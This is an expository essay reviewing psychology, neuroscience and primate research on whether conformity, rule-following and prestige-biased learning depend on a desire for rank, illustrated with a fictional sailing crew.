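Suppose Jon completely stopped caring what others thought of him but still cared about his friends. He would keep hot tea away from Ines's charts, and if he ruined one, he would replace it. He might be easier to live with, because he would have no reason to hide his mistakes.

Jon would be less reliable towards people he doesn't value, so he might be careless with Viktor's belongings. If his boat were one of ten that each dumped a little oil, his share of the harm might seem too small to bother him. He might also make amends at someone else's expense. Sznycer cites evidence that when a third person is present, guilty people may compensate their victim from that person's share rather than their own, as if Jon made amends to Ines by giving her Sam's reading lamp.

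Jon wouldn't learn table manners or practise his knots out of altruistic guilt unless his failings hurt someone. Deontological guilt could make him keep rules that protect nobody in particular, but only rules he had already accepted. Wanting the crew's approval would be enough to make him do the rest, even if he had no wish to rank above any of them.

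## Following norms to be right, to be accepted or out of respect for the rule

Jon could have reasons other than approval for coiling his ropes properly. Everyone else aboard coils them clockwise, and he may copy them because he assumes experienced sailors know how to stop a rope from kinking. Psychologists call this *informational conformity*, following others because they are probably right. He may instead want to fit in or avoid complaints, which would be *normative conformity*. Or he may coil them clockwise because that is the rule on this boat, even if he thinks either direction works and nobody will check.

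If Jon only wants to avoid kinks, he doesn't need to care about his rank or the crew's opinion of him. Respect for the rule doesn't require a wish for rank either, although some people may obey a rule because a superior made it. Normative conformity is the most likely of the three motives to involve rank, because Jon could lose standing as well as acceptance if the crew disapproved of him. Hofmans and van den Bos (2022), in *Social learning across adolescence*, trace this kind of conformity to social rewards "such as a sense of belonging, status or friendship" and to the fear of exclusion. An experiment can therefore show that people conform for normative reasons without showing whether they want belonging, status or friendship, or want to avoid exclusion.

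### Wrong answers about lines

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about 37% of the time. Asch described the people working for him as "a group of equals", so the students weren't deferring to anyone of higher rank. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, Asch concluded that the students conformed more to be accepted than because they thought the group was right.

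Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, thought that both informational and normative influence were at work. They defined informational influence as accepting what others say as evidence about reality. They defined normative influence, without mentioning rank, as conforming to others' positive expectations, which create solidarity when people meet them and alienation when they don't.

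Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's experiment with 101 students, each of whom had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer. Some students answered aloud in front of three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed what the other participants had chosen. Students who answered aloud copied 7.1 wrong answers on average, while those behind partitions copied 5.9. Asch's participants had averaged well under one error when they judged the lines alone, so privacy removed only a small part of the conformity. This suggests that much of the conformity was informational. But many of the students behind partitions hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous, so some of the remaining conformity may have been normative too.

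Another set of students behind partitions heard that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. They copied 12.5 wrong answers on average, more than twice as many as students without a prize. Seven of these 15 students spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody did when there was no prize. Copying these answers hurt the group, since each error counted against it. Copying also seems unlikely to have been a bid for rank, because agreeing from behind a partition would hardly raise a student above the others. However, students may have copied more because they assumed that people competing for a prize would look more carefully, which would make the others' answers better evidence.

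Deutsch and Gerard's definition also covers the expectations people have of themselves. In another version of their experiment, students behind partitions wrote down each judgement before seeing the others' answers and erased it afterwards, so nobody else would read it. They copied an average of only 3.9 wrong answers. Deutsch and Gerard attribute this to a wish to be true to oneself, though a written answer is also harder to misremember.

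Asch's main result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with five confederates and found that students gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity* lists this and a Bosnian study, which found 35%, as successful replications. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

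Franzen and Mader also paid some students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which reduced conformity to 25%. Money shouldn't change the answer of someone who believes the group is right, so some of the unpaid students probably gave answers they knew were wrong. But the payment may also have made students look harder at the lines. Conformity was just as strong on political questions, which have no correct answer. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of students said so too, compared with 29% who said so when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference across five political questions was 38 percentage points.

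If students conformed to win approval, those with the greatest need for approval should have conformed most. Franzen and Mader found no such relationship overall, and only a weak one among women. Self-esteem didn't predict conformity either. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that students wanted approval. But nearly everyone may dislike looking foolish in front of five strangers, in which case a questionnaire about general habits would do little to predict who conforms.

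### Human and computer advisers

Deutsch and Gerard noted that a measuring instrument can change someone's mind about which of two lines is longer, although nobody agrees with an instrument to win its approval. In *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) based an experiment on the same contrast between people and machines. People who yield to a computer are probably trying to be right, while anything that makes them yield to a person but not to a computer is probably social.

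Sixty participants watched 91 dots flash up in quick succession and marked where the first had appeared. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and then saw a partner's estimate. On half the trials the participant could move towards the partner's estimate, and on the other half the partner could move towards the participant's. Each participant worked with four partners in turn. Software generated all four, but participants believed that two were people they had just met and two were computers. One "person" and one "computer" were compliant and moved 57% of the way towards the participant's estimate on average. The other two were stubborn and moved 10% of the way. All four made equally accurate first estimates.

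Participants moved about a third of the way towards their partners overall. They moved further when they were less confident, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer, and this is the signature of informational conformity. The signature of normative conformity was reciprocity, or yielding more to a partner who had just yielded to them. It appeared only with supposed people. Let *c* be confidence divided by 6. When a human partner had come all the way over on the previous trial instead of staying put, the participant moved further by

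0.17 − 0.21*c*,

as a fraction of the distance between the two estimates. This is about 0.14 at the lowest level of confidence and practically nothing at the highest. So participants returned the favour mainly when they weren't sure of their own answer. With computers, the effect of the partner's yielding was close to zero.

Participants yielded more to compliant partners than to stubborn ones, even though they rated the accuracy of both kinds of human partner about equally. They also rated their own performance as worse than a stubborn partner's, so someone who cared only about accuracy should have yielded more to the stubborn partner.

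Yielding to someone's opinion is a small act of deference, so the experiment is also relevant to rank. Participants yielded more to compliant human partners as the experiment went on, which looks like an exchange between equals. Participants who wanted to rank above their partners should have accepted this deference and yielded little in return. Participants also yielded less to stubborn partners, which could be a refusal to rank below someone who ignored them or ordinary irritation at an uncooperative partner. Mahmoodi and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by letting participants watch the stubborn partner ignore everyone else just as much. That should weaken the reaction of participants who minded ranking lower, but not of those who simply disliked stubbornness.

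### What the brain studies can show

Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Mahmoodi and colleagues focused on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active when people change their minds. When participants revised their estimates, its activity varied with confidence for both kinds of partner. With human partners only, the effect of confidence also depended on how much the partner had just yielded. Neither pattern appeared when the partner revised.

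Two other regions, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, help people think about other minds. Activity in both varied with how far a human partner had yielded to the participant. When the participant's turn came, activity in the temporoparietal junction was most closely linked to activity in the dACC if the partner had yielded a lot and the participant was unsure. This suggests that the temporoparietal junction supplies information about what the participant owes the partner, and that the dACC combines it with confidence. The evidence is thin, because the combined effect in the dACC only just reached statistical significance and a search of the whole brain found no area where activity varied with the partner's yielding.

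Scans show only which activity accompanies a decision. To test for a cause, Li, Wang and colleagues passed a weak electric current through participants' heads, aimed at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area behind the forehead that helps people compare values (*Modulating the Activity of vmPFC Regulates Informational Social Conformity*, 2020). Sixty-one people then judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange, saw what three others had supposedly answered, and judged again. When most of the others disagreed with them, people who had received a current meant to reduce activity in the area switched to the majority's answer 48% of the time, compared with 36% after a sham treatment and 35% after a current in the opposite direction.

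A wish to be right could explain even more conformity than Li and colleagues found. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, and three people disagree with you. The odds that they are right are *p*²/(1 − *p*)² to 1, because your answer offsets one of theirs. Participants thought they were right about 55% of the time, so the odds were 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Someone who wanted only to be right, and thought the others equally accurate, should therefore always switch, but people in the sham group switched 56% of the time. They were right about 80% of the time, and if they had known this and assumed the same of the others, they would have put the probability that the other three were right at 94%.

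Li and colleagues call the conformity informational because they paid participants for accuracy and kept them apart. But participants thought the others were real people, and the study had no computer partner for comparison, so the current might also have affected any wish to agree. The second electrode was over visual areas at the back of the head, which is a concern because the task was to judge colours.

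Neither study measured how much participants wanted rank. A brain region may respond when a partner yields, but its activity doesn't show whether the participant sees the yielding as a courtesy or a small victory. Researchers would have to measure both norm-following and rank-seeking to find a dissociation between them.

### Obeying a rule alone

Some philosophers and social theorists hold that people also obey rules simply because they are rules. Hoeft et al. (2025) describe the philosopher Joseph Raz's version of this idea, in which a law replaces people's own weighing of the reasons for and against an action, rather than adding another reason. This simplifies decisions when little is at stake. For example, a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at night may not have considered what the stop achieves.

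Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, put people in much the same position. Each participant moved a circle across a computer screen to a red traffic light and then a finishing line. They started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. The light took 12 seconds to turn green. The experimenters told participants that the rule was to wait for green, but also that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Each participant did the task alone, breaking the rule harmed no one and carried no penalty, and the experimenters couldn't identify the participants.

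Even so, 70% of the 4,970 people in one version waited for the light. In another version, participants first had to answer questions about how much waiting would cost them, and 58% waited. When the experimenters replaced the light with a cross that participants had to watch until it disappeared, 60% obeyed, so this wasn't just a habit from real traffic lights. On average, participants gave up nearly half of what they could have earned.

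Gächter and colleagues divide the causes of rule-following into respect for the rule, incentives such as punishment, social expectations, and concern for others. Their basic task removes concern for others and gives people an incentive to disobey, which leaves respect for the rule and social expectations as reasons to obey. Social expectations can affect even people who are alone, because they can think about what others would do or approve of. Most observers regarded breaking the task's rule as inappropriate, even though the rule was pointless.

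To separate respect for the rule from expectations about other people, Gächter and colleagues asked participants to decide in advance what they would do in each of several situations. In one group, 35% would follow the rule if at most a fifth of other people disapproved of breaking it, and 56% would if more than four fifths disapproved. In a second group, the share who would follow it rose from 29% to 56% as more people obeyed. Combining these groups with a later replication, the researchers estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, which they take as a minimum for respect for rules.

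The estimate is useful, but it doesn't fully isolate respect for the rule. One group considered disapproval and the other considered obedience, so nobody had to say what they would do if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule and hardly anyone obeyed it. Some participants may also have obeyed out of a habit they learned through approval, as Byrnes suggests people do when they follow rules in private. People prone to shame were more likely to obey, which is what we would expect if they were imagining an audience.

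The experimenter had also stated the rule, so one person apparently wanted participants to follow it. Gächter and colleagues don't see this as a flaw, since rules always demand something, but they acknowledge relying on the experimenter's authority. Some participants may have obeyed because they saw the experimenter as a superior, which would involve rank, though not a wish to raise their own. Researchers could test this by having a fellow participant state the rule instead.

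Whatever their reason for waiting, these people weren't improving their position among others. They had no companions to impress or outdo, and nobody could ever credit them personally with obeying, so a person without a status drive could have behaved the same way.

### Acceptance, fear of punishment or standing

Gächter and colleagues tested how fear of punishment and concern for others affect obedience by adding these reasons to obey one at a time. The table shows the results for participants who had first answered questions about the cost of waiting.

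| Consequence of breaking the rule | People who obeyed |
|---|---|
| None, apart from earning more | 55% |
| A charity loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The charity loses the donation, and the rule-breaker has a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The charity loses the donation, and the rule-breaker has a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

A small risk of punishment made almost no difference, and a large one made less difference than we might expect, given that more than half of the participants obeyed without it. So fear of punishment can't be the main reason for obeying this rule. But the penalty was only money, and people may fear a friend's contempt more than losing a dollar.

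Other people's example affected rule-following about as much as strong punishment did. When participants watched six others jump the light, 55% still waited, compared with 77% of those who repeated the task alone. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* that violations lead to more violations. We would expect this if people use others' behaviour to work out what is acceptable. It is harder to explain as competition for rank, because anyone trying to look better than the rule-breakers would have had more reason to wait.

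Norms can also require people to disagree. Toelch, Pooresmaeili and Dolan (2018), in *Neural substrates of norm compliance in perceptual decisions*, asked players which way a cloud of dots was moving and showed them two other players' answers. On some trials, players could earn a bonus for the other two by agreeing with them, and on others by contradicting them, as long as the answers they gave were correct. Players agreed more when agreeing earned the bonus and less when contradicting did, although the bonus never went to them. Seeing the others' answers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when there was no bonus, but not when there was one. Players therefore gave up some accuracy, and with it some of their own pay, to follow a norm of helping others. They may have done this out of generosity, but they also knew that the experimenters would announce how much each player had earned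 for the others, so a desire to be seen as the most generous could also explain their behavior. Announcing only the group's total would remove that motive.

Comparing people at different ranks is a more direct way to look for a concern with standing. Sociologists have long suspected that people in the middle of a hierarchy conform most, because those at the top can be unconventional with little risk and those at the bottom have little to lose. Evidence from the markets for legal services in Silicon Valley and for investment advice fits this idea, though critics argue that the pattern also depends on the status people inherit from their social group. *Squeezed in the Middle* reports experiments that assigned people high, middle or low status. Those in the middle were less creative than the others when they expected to be evaluated. The proposed explanation is that they feared losing their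 status.

If that reason is right, people do sometimes play safe to protect their standing. But, as with shame, they may fear losing regard rather than rank. The need to belong could also produce this curve. High-ranking members are sure of their place, members at the bottom may have given up on theirs, and those in the middle still have a place to lose. Researchers could separate these motives by guaranteeing some middle-ranking members a permanent place in the group but not their rank, and guaranteeing others their rank but not their place. If Jon knew he would sail with the crew again next year but still copied everyone's habits until the crew had chosen a watch leader, he would probably be thinking about his standing.

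Asking people how much they conform wouldn't settle the matter. *When Group Members Admit To Being Conformist* treats their answers as partly strategic, with members presenting themselves differently depending on their rank. A newcomer may want to seem loyal, while a leader may prefer to seem independent.

Some of the clearest evidence that rank affects whom people agree with comes from people who avoid agreeing. Geoffrey Cohen and Mitchell Prinstein found that adolescent boys moved towards antisocial opinions when popular boys seemed to hold them, but adopted the opposite opinions when unpopular boys did. A boy who only wanted to be accepted by whoever was present would have agreed with both. The boys may have wanted to distance themselves from low rank, or to win the popular boys' friendship, which they thought agreeing with the unpopular ones would make less likely.

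### Conformity in other apes

Chimpanzees compete for rank, so we might expect them to follow norms if a concern for rank were enough to make an animal do so. They do have local habits. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (Gruber, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which two wild communities in Uganda found honey in a hole too deep to reach into. Chimpanzees in the Kanyawara community dipped sticks into the honey, while those in the Sonso community soaked it up with chewed leaves. All the Kanyawara chimpanzees knew how to make leaf sponges, but none used one for the honey.

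A shared habit isn't a norm unless others expect it, and these chimpanzees may just have used the tool they associated with hidden food. Gruber and colleagues suggest testing apes the way Deutsch and Gerard tested students. If an ape uses the majority's method in company but a different one when alone, it is probably conforming for social reasons. Gruber and colleagues knew of no such experiment with non-human primates, and found no good evidence of normative conformity in any animal. Punishing individuals who depart from the group's ways would be another sign of a norm, but when biologists describe punishment in animals, they usually mean retaliation by the injured party.

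Gruber and colleagues suggest that apes lack a mental ability rather than a motive. To follow a norm as a norm, an animal would have to represent what others believe about how things should be done, and apes may be unable to do this. If so, a chimpanzee could care a lot about its rank and still have no norms to follow, which counts against the idea that rank-seeking alone produces norm-following. But humans might need both the ability and the motive, so this doesn't show that they could follow norms without caring about rank. The people who waited alone at a red light on a screen are better evidence that they could.

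## Learning from prestigious people without wanting prestige

Newcomers can't copy everyone, and Jon mostly copies Ines. He ties knots her way, asks her about the weather and has started drinking his coffee black because she does. This is *prestige-biased learning*, a preference for copying people whom others respect, attend to or copy. People learn both skills and norms this way, so it matters whether this kind of learning depends on wanting prestige. Jon responds to Ines's prestige but may not want any himself.

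### How skill turns into prestige

Henrich and Gil-White argue in *The evolution of prestige* that once our ancestors could learn complicated techniques from each other, those who copied a good hunter did better than those who copied a bad one. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who could rank the people around them by skill and copy the best.

Learners then had to compete for time with the best hunters, and they offered deference in exchange. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, list help with projects, giving way in conversation, public praise and gifts as forms of this deference. They quote an anthropologist's account of the Andaman Islands, where younger men attached themselves to a skilled and generous man, brought him presents and helped him cut canoes.

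Other people can use this deference to decide whom to learn from. A newcomer who can't yet tell good hunting from bad can start by copying the person everyone listens to. Selection would have favoured this shortcut too, and it means people can become popular partly because they are already popular.

The theory also predicts that learners will copy more than they need. A girl who watches the best hunter can't tell whether he succeeds because he leaves early, eats carrots, prays before he shoots or puts a third feather on his arrows, so she copies most of it. Henrich and colleagues report a similar pattern in Fiji, where villagers who thought someone was the best yam grower were about seven times more willing to learn about yams from that person, and two to three times more willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants from them.

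### What the learner has to want

To learn this way, Jon has to notice whom others copy and want something the skill brings, such as a safe passage. He may also have to defer to Ines, which someone who cared about rank would dislike. He has to compete with other learners for her time, but he may want only her time, not a higher rank than theirs.

A small model makes this clearer. Suppose Jon wants to learn a splice and can copy Ines, Olga or Viktor. Other people have copied Ines five times, Olga twice and Viktor never. Let each person's score, *n*, be one plus the number of times others have copied them, so that even Viktor has a chance. If Jon copies people in proportion to their scores, the probability that he copies a particular person is

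*n*/*N*,

where *N* is the sum of the three scores. This gives 60% for Ines, 30% for Olga and 10% for Viktor. If he copies Ines, her score rises from 6 to 7, and the next learner will copy her with a probability of 7/11, or 64%.

The formula doesn't include Jon's own rank, so the probabilities would be the same whether he were the most admired splicer in the harbour or nobody had ever copied him. He also gains nothing in the model if others start to copy him.

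*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, in which learners raise each score to a power *s*. When *s* is above 1, popular people get more than their proportional share of copying. Morgan and colleagues estimated *s* at 2.76 from an experiment with human participants. At that value, and with nothing else to go on, Jon would copy Ines 87% of the time, Olga 13% and Viktor less than 1%. In a simulation of 400 equally skilled people, everyone ended up following a single person once *s* reached 1.5, provided that distance didn't matter. The simulated people could stick with their own beliefs, and were more likely to do so if others had copied them, but they got no reward for becoming popular.

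*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) compares two kinds of cue to prestige. First-order cues are features of the person, such as clothes or a job title, and second-order cues are how others treat the person. In the simulation of first-order cues, ten of the 100 agents had a fixed prestige ten times that of the rest. In the simulation of second-order cues, all agents started equal and gained prestige whenever another agent chose to copy them. Influence became much more concentrated in the second simulation, with almost everyone copying the same agent. Even when these agents often changed their habits at random, one habit could still take over nearly the whole population and then suddenly give way to the other. When prestige was fixed and random changes were equally frequent, neither habit took over for long.

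A steep hierarchy of influence can therefore arise even if nobody seeks influence. The simulations show that this kind of learning works without ambition, but they can't show whether real learners are ambitious.

### From deference to ambition

A defender of the status drive can reply that this leaves out Ines's side of the exchange. In Arizona State University's *From leadership to influencers* (2026), Thomas Morgan describes a "talent marketplace" in which people can turn a skill into status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that higher-status men tend to have somewhat greater reproductive success. Suppose some people are born with a stronger wish for deference and work harder to earn it. If the extra deference is worth more than the effort, they will leave more descendants, who will tend to inherit the wish. A species with prestige-biased learning should therefore come to have prestige-seekers.

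This argument could explain why people would want rank and not just esteem. Learners have limited time and prefer the best teacher available. In the small model with *s* at 2.76, Ines has twice Olga's score but is copied nearly seven times as often. If everyone's score doubled, nobody's share of the copying would change. The doubling would please someone who wanted only to be valued more than before, but it would bring them no extra followers. Selection could therefore favour people who cared about being ahead of others.

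However, this claim is about which motives evolve, not how copying works in someone's head. A town where people buy bread will soon have bakers who want customers, but people can buy bread without wanting customers of their own. Jon may have inherited both a tendency to copy prestigious people and a wish for prestige. Unless the two depend on the same brain circuit, he could lose the wish and still copy Ines.

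Selection also might not favour ambition. A wish for deference helps only if it brings more deference, and openly seeking it can backfire. Henrich and colleagues note that Kalahari hunters who make several kills in a row take time off to avoid envy. Selection might instead favour skill, generosity or pleasure in being valued.

Henrich and colleagues' mathematical model shows how copying leaders could favour generosity. In each group, a leader either contributes to a joint project or doesn't, and each follower copies the leader with probability *p*. Any two followers both copy the leader with probability *p*². If *p* is 0.5, followers in a large group are about as alike in their behaviour as half-brothers are in their genes. Cooperation can then spread through culture without punishment or concern for reputation, as long as followers keep the habit and pass it on. If they only go along with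 the leader at the time, it can't spread in large groups. Once cooperation spreads, selection can also favour genes that make leaders more generous, because followers copy a leader's contribution and the leader shares in the proceeds. In large groups this works only if the genes have little effect on followers. The model doesn't show whether selection would also favour ambition.

Even if prestige-biased learning produces ambitious people, they needn't have been born ambitious. In Ihara's *Spread of costly prestige-seeking behavior by social learning* (2008), high-status people have more influence than others but no more children. Values that lead people to seek prestige can spread through such a population, even if seeking it leaves people with fewer children. Others copy the people who seek prestige and get it, and may pick up their ambition along with their other habits. Learners without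 an inborn status drive could create a very status-conscious society this way.

### Popularity as a clue to the right answer

If people copy prestigious individuals to learn, they should rely on prestige when it reflects skill and when they can't observe skill directly. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, tested both predictions with 269 people, who took a 100-question quiz in groups of up to ten. For each question, participants could choose between two answers or copy someone else's choice. Participants who scored above 85% earned a $20 bonus.

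During the first 40 questions, participants who wanted to copy saw either the others' scores or only random ID numbers. For the other 60, they could choose between two kinds of information about the people they might copy. The table shows their choices, with estimates converted to percentages.

| Information in the first round | Choice in the second round | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Times copied or ID number | Times copied, 96% |
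| Scores | Times copied or score | Score, 97% |
| ID numbers | Times copied or ID number | Times copied, 83% (plausible range 45% to 97%) |

The first two results fit the theory well, but the third is less clear. When earlier copiers had seen only random numbers, their choices gave no information about skill, so participants had no reason to care who had been popular. Brand and colleagues found no strong evidence that they did care, but the estimate points toward an effect and is too uncertain to rule one out.

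The preference for scores also suggests that participants copied popular people to get the right answers, not to share in their prestige. If they had wanted prestige, they should have kept copying popular people when scores were available, but they switched to using scores. However, the players were anonymous, so nobody could gain much prestige by resembling them. People may have other motives when they copy someone famous, such as by buying the same jacket as a film star.

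In real groups, too, people seem to distinguish respect from relevant knowledge. Brand and colleagues describe another of their studies, in which volunteer groups in Cornwall chose a member to answer a bonus quiz round for them and picked the highest scorer over the most respected member. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that people prefer to learn from those who gained their prestige in the subject at hand.

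*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which participants were less discriminating. Curtis Atkisson and colleagues had people design virtual arrowheads and told them how long others had looked at each design. Participants used these viewing times as much as actual scores, even though the times were unrelated to success. They may have become used to relying on viewing times because they saw only those in the first two rounds.

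In a study by Morgan and colleagues, 800 participants judged whether a display had more blue or yellow dots. After 40 of the 50 judgements, they had to choose a group member to copy. They could see how often others had copied each member, and how accurate each had been on the last one, three, five or ten trials. Their pay depended on their own accuracy and that of the people they copied. They gave popularity 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy when they saw accuracy for only one trial, but 0.40 times as much when they saw it for ten.

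This looks like a sensible way to find good answers, but popularity was least closely related to accuracy in the groups that relied on it most, because earlier copiers there had also known little about one another's skill. People may fall back on popularity when they lack better information, even if it is a poor guide to accuracy.

Morgan and colleagues required participants to copy someone, so anyone who disliked deferring couldn't refuse. Brand and colleagues let participants choose whether to copy, and 155 of the 225 people who finished the quiz copied on fewer than ten questions. In an earlier version, some participants had said that "copying" felt like cheating. Others may have disliked admitting that someone else knew better, in which case a concern for rank would make people learn *less* from others.

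### Children and chimpanzees

In Chudek, Heller and colleagues' *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), 23 children aged three and four watched a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched one of the women for ten seconds and ignored the other. The women then appeared separately, choosing between objects, foods and drinks or naming an unfamiliar object. The odds that children would copy a woman were 2.37 times greater if the bystanders had watched her.

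In a second study, with 48 children, the effect was limited to the kind of activity the bystanders had watched. Children who had seen the bystanders watch a woman use objects copied how she used other objects but not her food choices, and the reverse was true when the bystanders had watched her eat. Overall, children copied her 69% of the time in the same kind of activity and 52% of the time, close to chance, in the other kind. This doesn't fit the prediction that people copy prestigious individuals broadly.

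The children showed no preference for the watched woman as a playmate. Only 22 of them would say whom the bystanders had looked at, and 12 of those were right. So they could respond to other people's attention without remembering it or wanting the woman's company. This makes it unlikely that they copied her to gain status by association, though wanting to play with someone is only a rough sign of that motive.

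The effect may also be fragile. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a later study by Chudek and others in which children watched adults use unnecessary steps to get stickers out of a puzzle box. Children were just as likely to copy these steps from an adult whom bystanders had ignored as from one they had paid attention to. In another experiment, five-year-olds copied more unnecessary steps from their head teacher than from a researcher or a stranger, but they also knew the head teacher well and were used to obeying her.

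Chimpanzees also copy some individuals more than others. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010) trained two females in each of two groups to put plastic tokens into a container for food, one using a spotted container and the other a striped one. The rest of the group watched them for ten days and then had a turn. Both groups put most of their tokens into the container used by the older, higher-ranking female, who had also successfully introduced new behaviours before.

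The female the chimpanzees copied differed from the other in age, rank and past success, so the experiment can't show which of these they responded to. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because they sat equally close to both females and nobody saw any aggression over the task. But if they copied her because she had been right before, her rank may not have mattered. A better test would compare a high-ranking female who had never introduced a behaviour with a low-ranking female of similar age who had.

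### Prestige and skill outside the laboratory

Learning from prestigious people is a useful shortcut only if they know more than others, and the field evidence for this is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe one study of the Tsimane' in which men's knowledge of medicinal plants was unrelated to their prestige. However, the study measured prestige by asking who was important, and most of the men named held official positions. In another study, good Tsimane' hunters were highly respected but had no more influence than others over disputes at village meetings. Education and fluent Spanish predicted influence better, probably because village life had changed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters were better archers, drew stronger bows and knew more animal calls, though they didn't have better eyesight.

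These studies compare prestige with skill and provide little evidence about who copies whom. A survey of texts on leadership in 60 cultures linked prestige to knowledge and skill but found little evidence that people preferred to copy prestigious individuals, possibly because earlier anthropologists weren't interested in how people learn. In Fiji, women learned which foods to avoid during pregnancy mostly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter said they had learned from women respected for their wisdom. Relatives are easier to reach than experts and may know enough about which foods to avoid.

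### Measuring ambition and copying together

None of these experiments measured participants' desire for status, and Jiménez and Mesoudi's review describes no study that measured both that desire and how much people copy prestigious people. These studies therefore don't show whether people who don't care about status copy prestigious people as much as everyone else does. The claim that prestige-biased learning doesn't need a desire for status rests on how the learning works and on what participants did when they could see real scores.

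Researchers could test this by measuring people's desire for status some weeks before giving them a quiz like the one Brand and colleagues used. If copying depends on ambition, people with little desire for status should ignore how often others have been copied, even when it is the best clue they have. These people should use that clue as much as anyone else if copying depends only on wanting the right answer.

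The researchers should also vary how well participants think they are doing compared with others. In the arrowhead experiment, people relied more on others' popularity and success after several bad rounds. A bad round is a reason to look for help, but it can also make people feel that they are falling behind. Telling some participants that everyone else had done just as badly would remove that feeling but leave the need for help.

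## When norms, self-conscious emotions and rank awareness appear in children

Most adults recognise rank, care about their own rank and care what others think of them, so it is hard to tell which of these traits they need in order to follow norms. Children may acquire the traits at different ages. Suppose two-year-old Mia knows that Leo always gets the nursery's only tricycle. She recognises his rank, but she may want the tricycle without minding that he ranks above her. She may also want her teacher to be pleased with her without caring whether the teacher is more pleased with Leo.

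If children like Mia follow norms before they care about their own rank, norm-following can at least begin without a rank motive.

### Recognising who will win

Infants expect the larger of two opponents to win. Thomsen and colleagues showed this in *Big and Mighty* (2011), through five experiments with 144 infants, who watched animations of a large block and a small one, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a platform separately, in opposite directions. Then they met in the middle and bumped into each other three times, until one bowed down and moved aside. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. The table shows how many seconds they looked at the final picture in one experiment, with 16 infants in each age group.

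| Age | Large block gave way | Small block gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 9 months | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 months | 21.7 | 14.4 |
| 12 to 13 months | 29.0 | 18.0 |

The difference was clear at 12 to 13 months, but barely statistically significant at 10 months. When the blocks made the same movements without getting in each other's way, infants looked at both for about the same time, so they weren't simply attracted by a large moving object.

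Infants also take allies into account. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships* (2022), Pun, Birch and Baron found that infants aged 9 to 12 months expected the member of a larger group to win a conflict, but only if the rest of the group could see it. Findings are less consistent on the age at which infants expect a past winner with no physical advantage to win again. Mascaro and Csibra found this expectation at 15 months, whereas *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* (2021) reports it at 18 months but not at 15.

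These infants were only watching. People can predict which football team will win without supporting either one, so predicting a winner doesn't require wanting to win.

Toddlers seem to like winners, but not those who win by force. Thomas, Abramyan and colleagues (2016), in *Preferring the Mighty to the Meek*, acted out a similar conflict with puppets for 22 children aged 21 to 31 months. When the children were allowed to reach for a puppet, 18 chose the winner. When the puppets made similar movements without a conflict, 11 of 21 other children chose the one that crossed the stage. Ashbach (2019) reports in *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* that 18 of 22 toddlers chose the loser when the winner had knocked it out of the way. Younger infants preferred the puppet that gave way even when the winner used no force. Toddlers may see someone whom others obey willingly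 as a useful friend, but that doesn't mean they want to be obeyed themselves.

These preferences call for caution because a famous result from the same kind of reaching test has failed to replicate. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a preregistered replication attempt across many laboratories, in which about 49% of infants chose the helper, no better than chance. Toddlers are older and may have firmer preferences, but the studies of winners tested only about 20 children at a time. *Toddlers' sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* (2023) also reports that toddlers looked longer at faces that appeared less dominant.

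Older children distinguish respect from fear more reliably. Margoni, Nava and Surian (2026), in *Preschoolers, but not yet toddlers, prefer to allocate epistemic trust to leaders*, showed 445 Italian children a leader whom others bowed to and a bully who hit them. The leader and the bully used the same new word for different objects. Among children who chose one of these objects, 65% of three- and four-year-olds and 84% of nine- and ten-year-olds accepted the leader's use of the word. Toddlers accepted the bully's use more often, but not reliably so. Culture may also matter. Margoni and colleagues cite research in which Japanese children trusted a subordinate character over a dominant one, while Norwegian children trusted both equally.

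### Embarrassment, pride and shame

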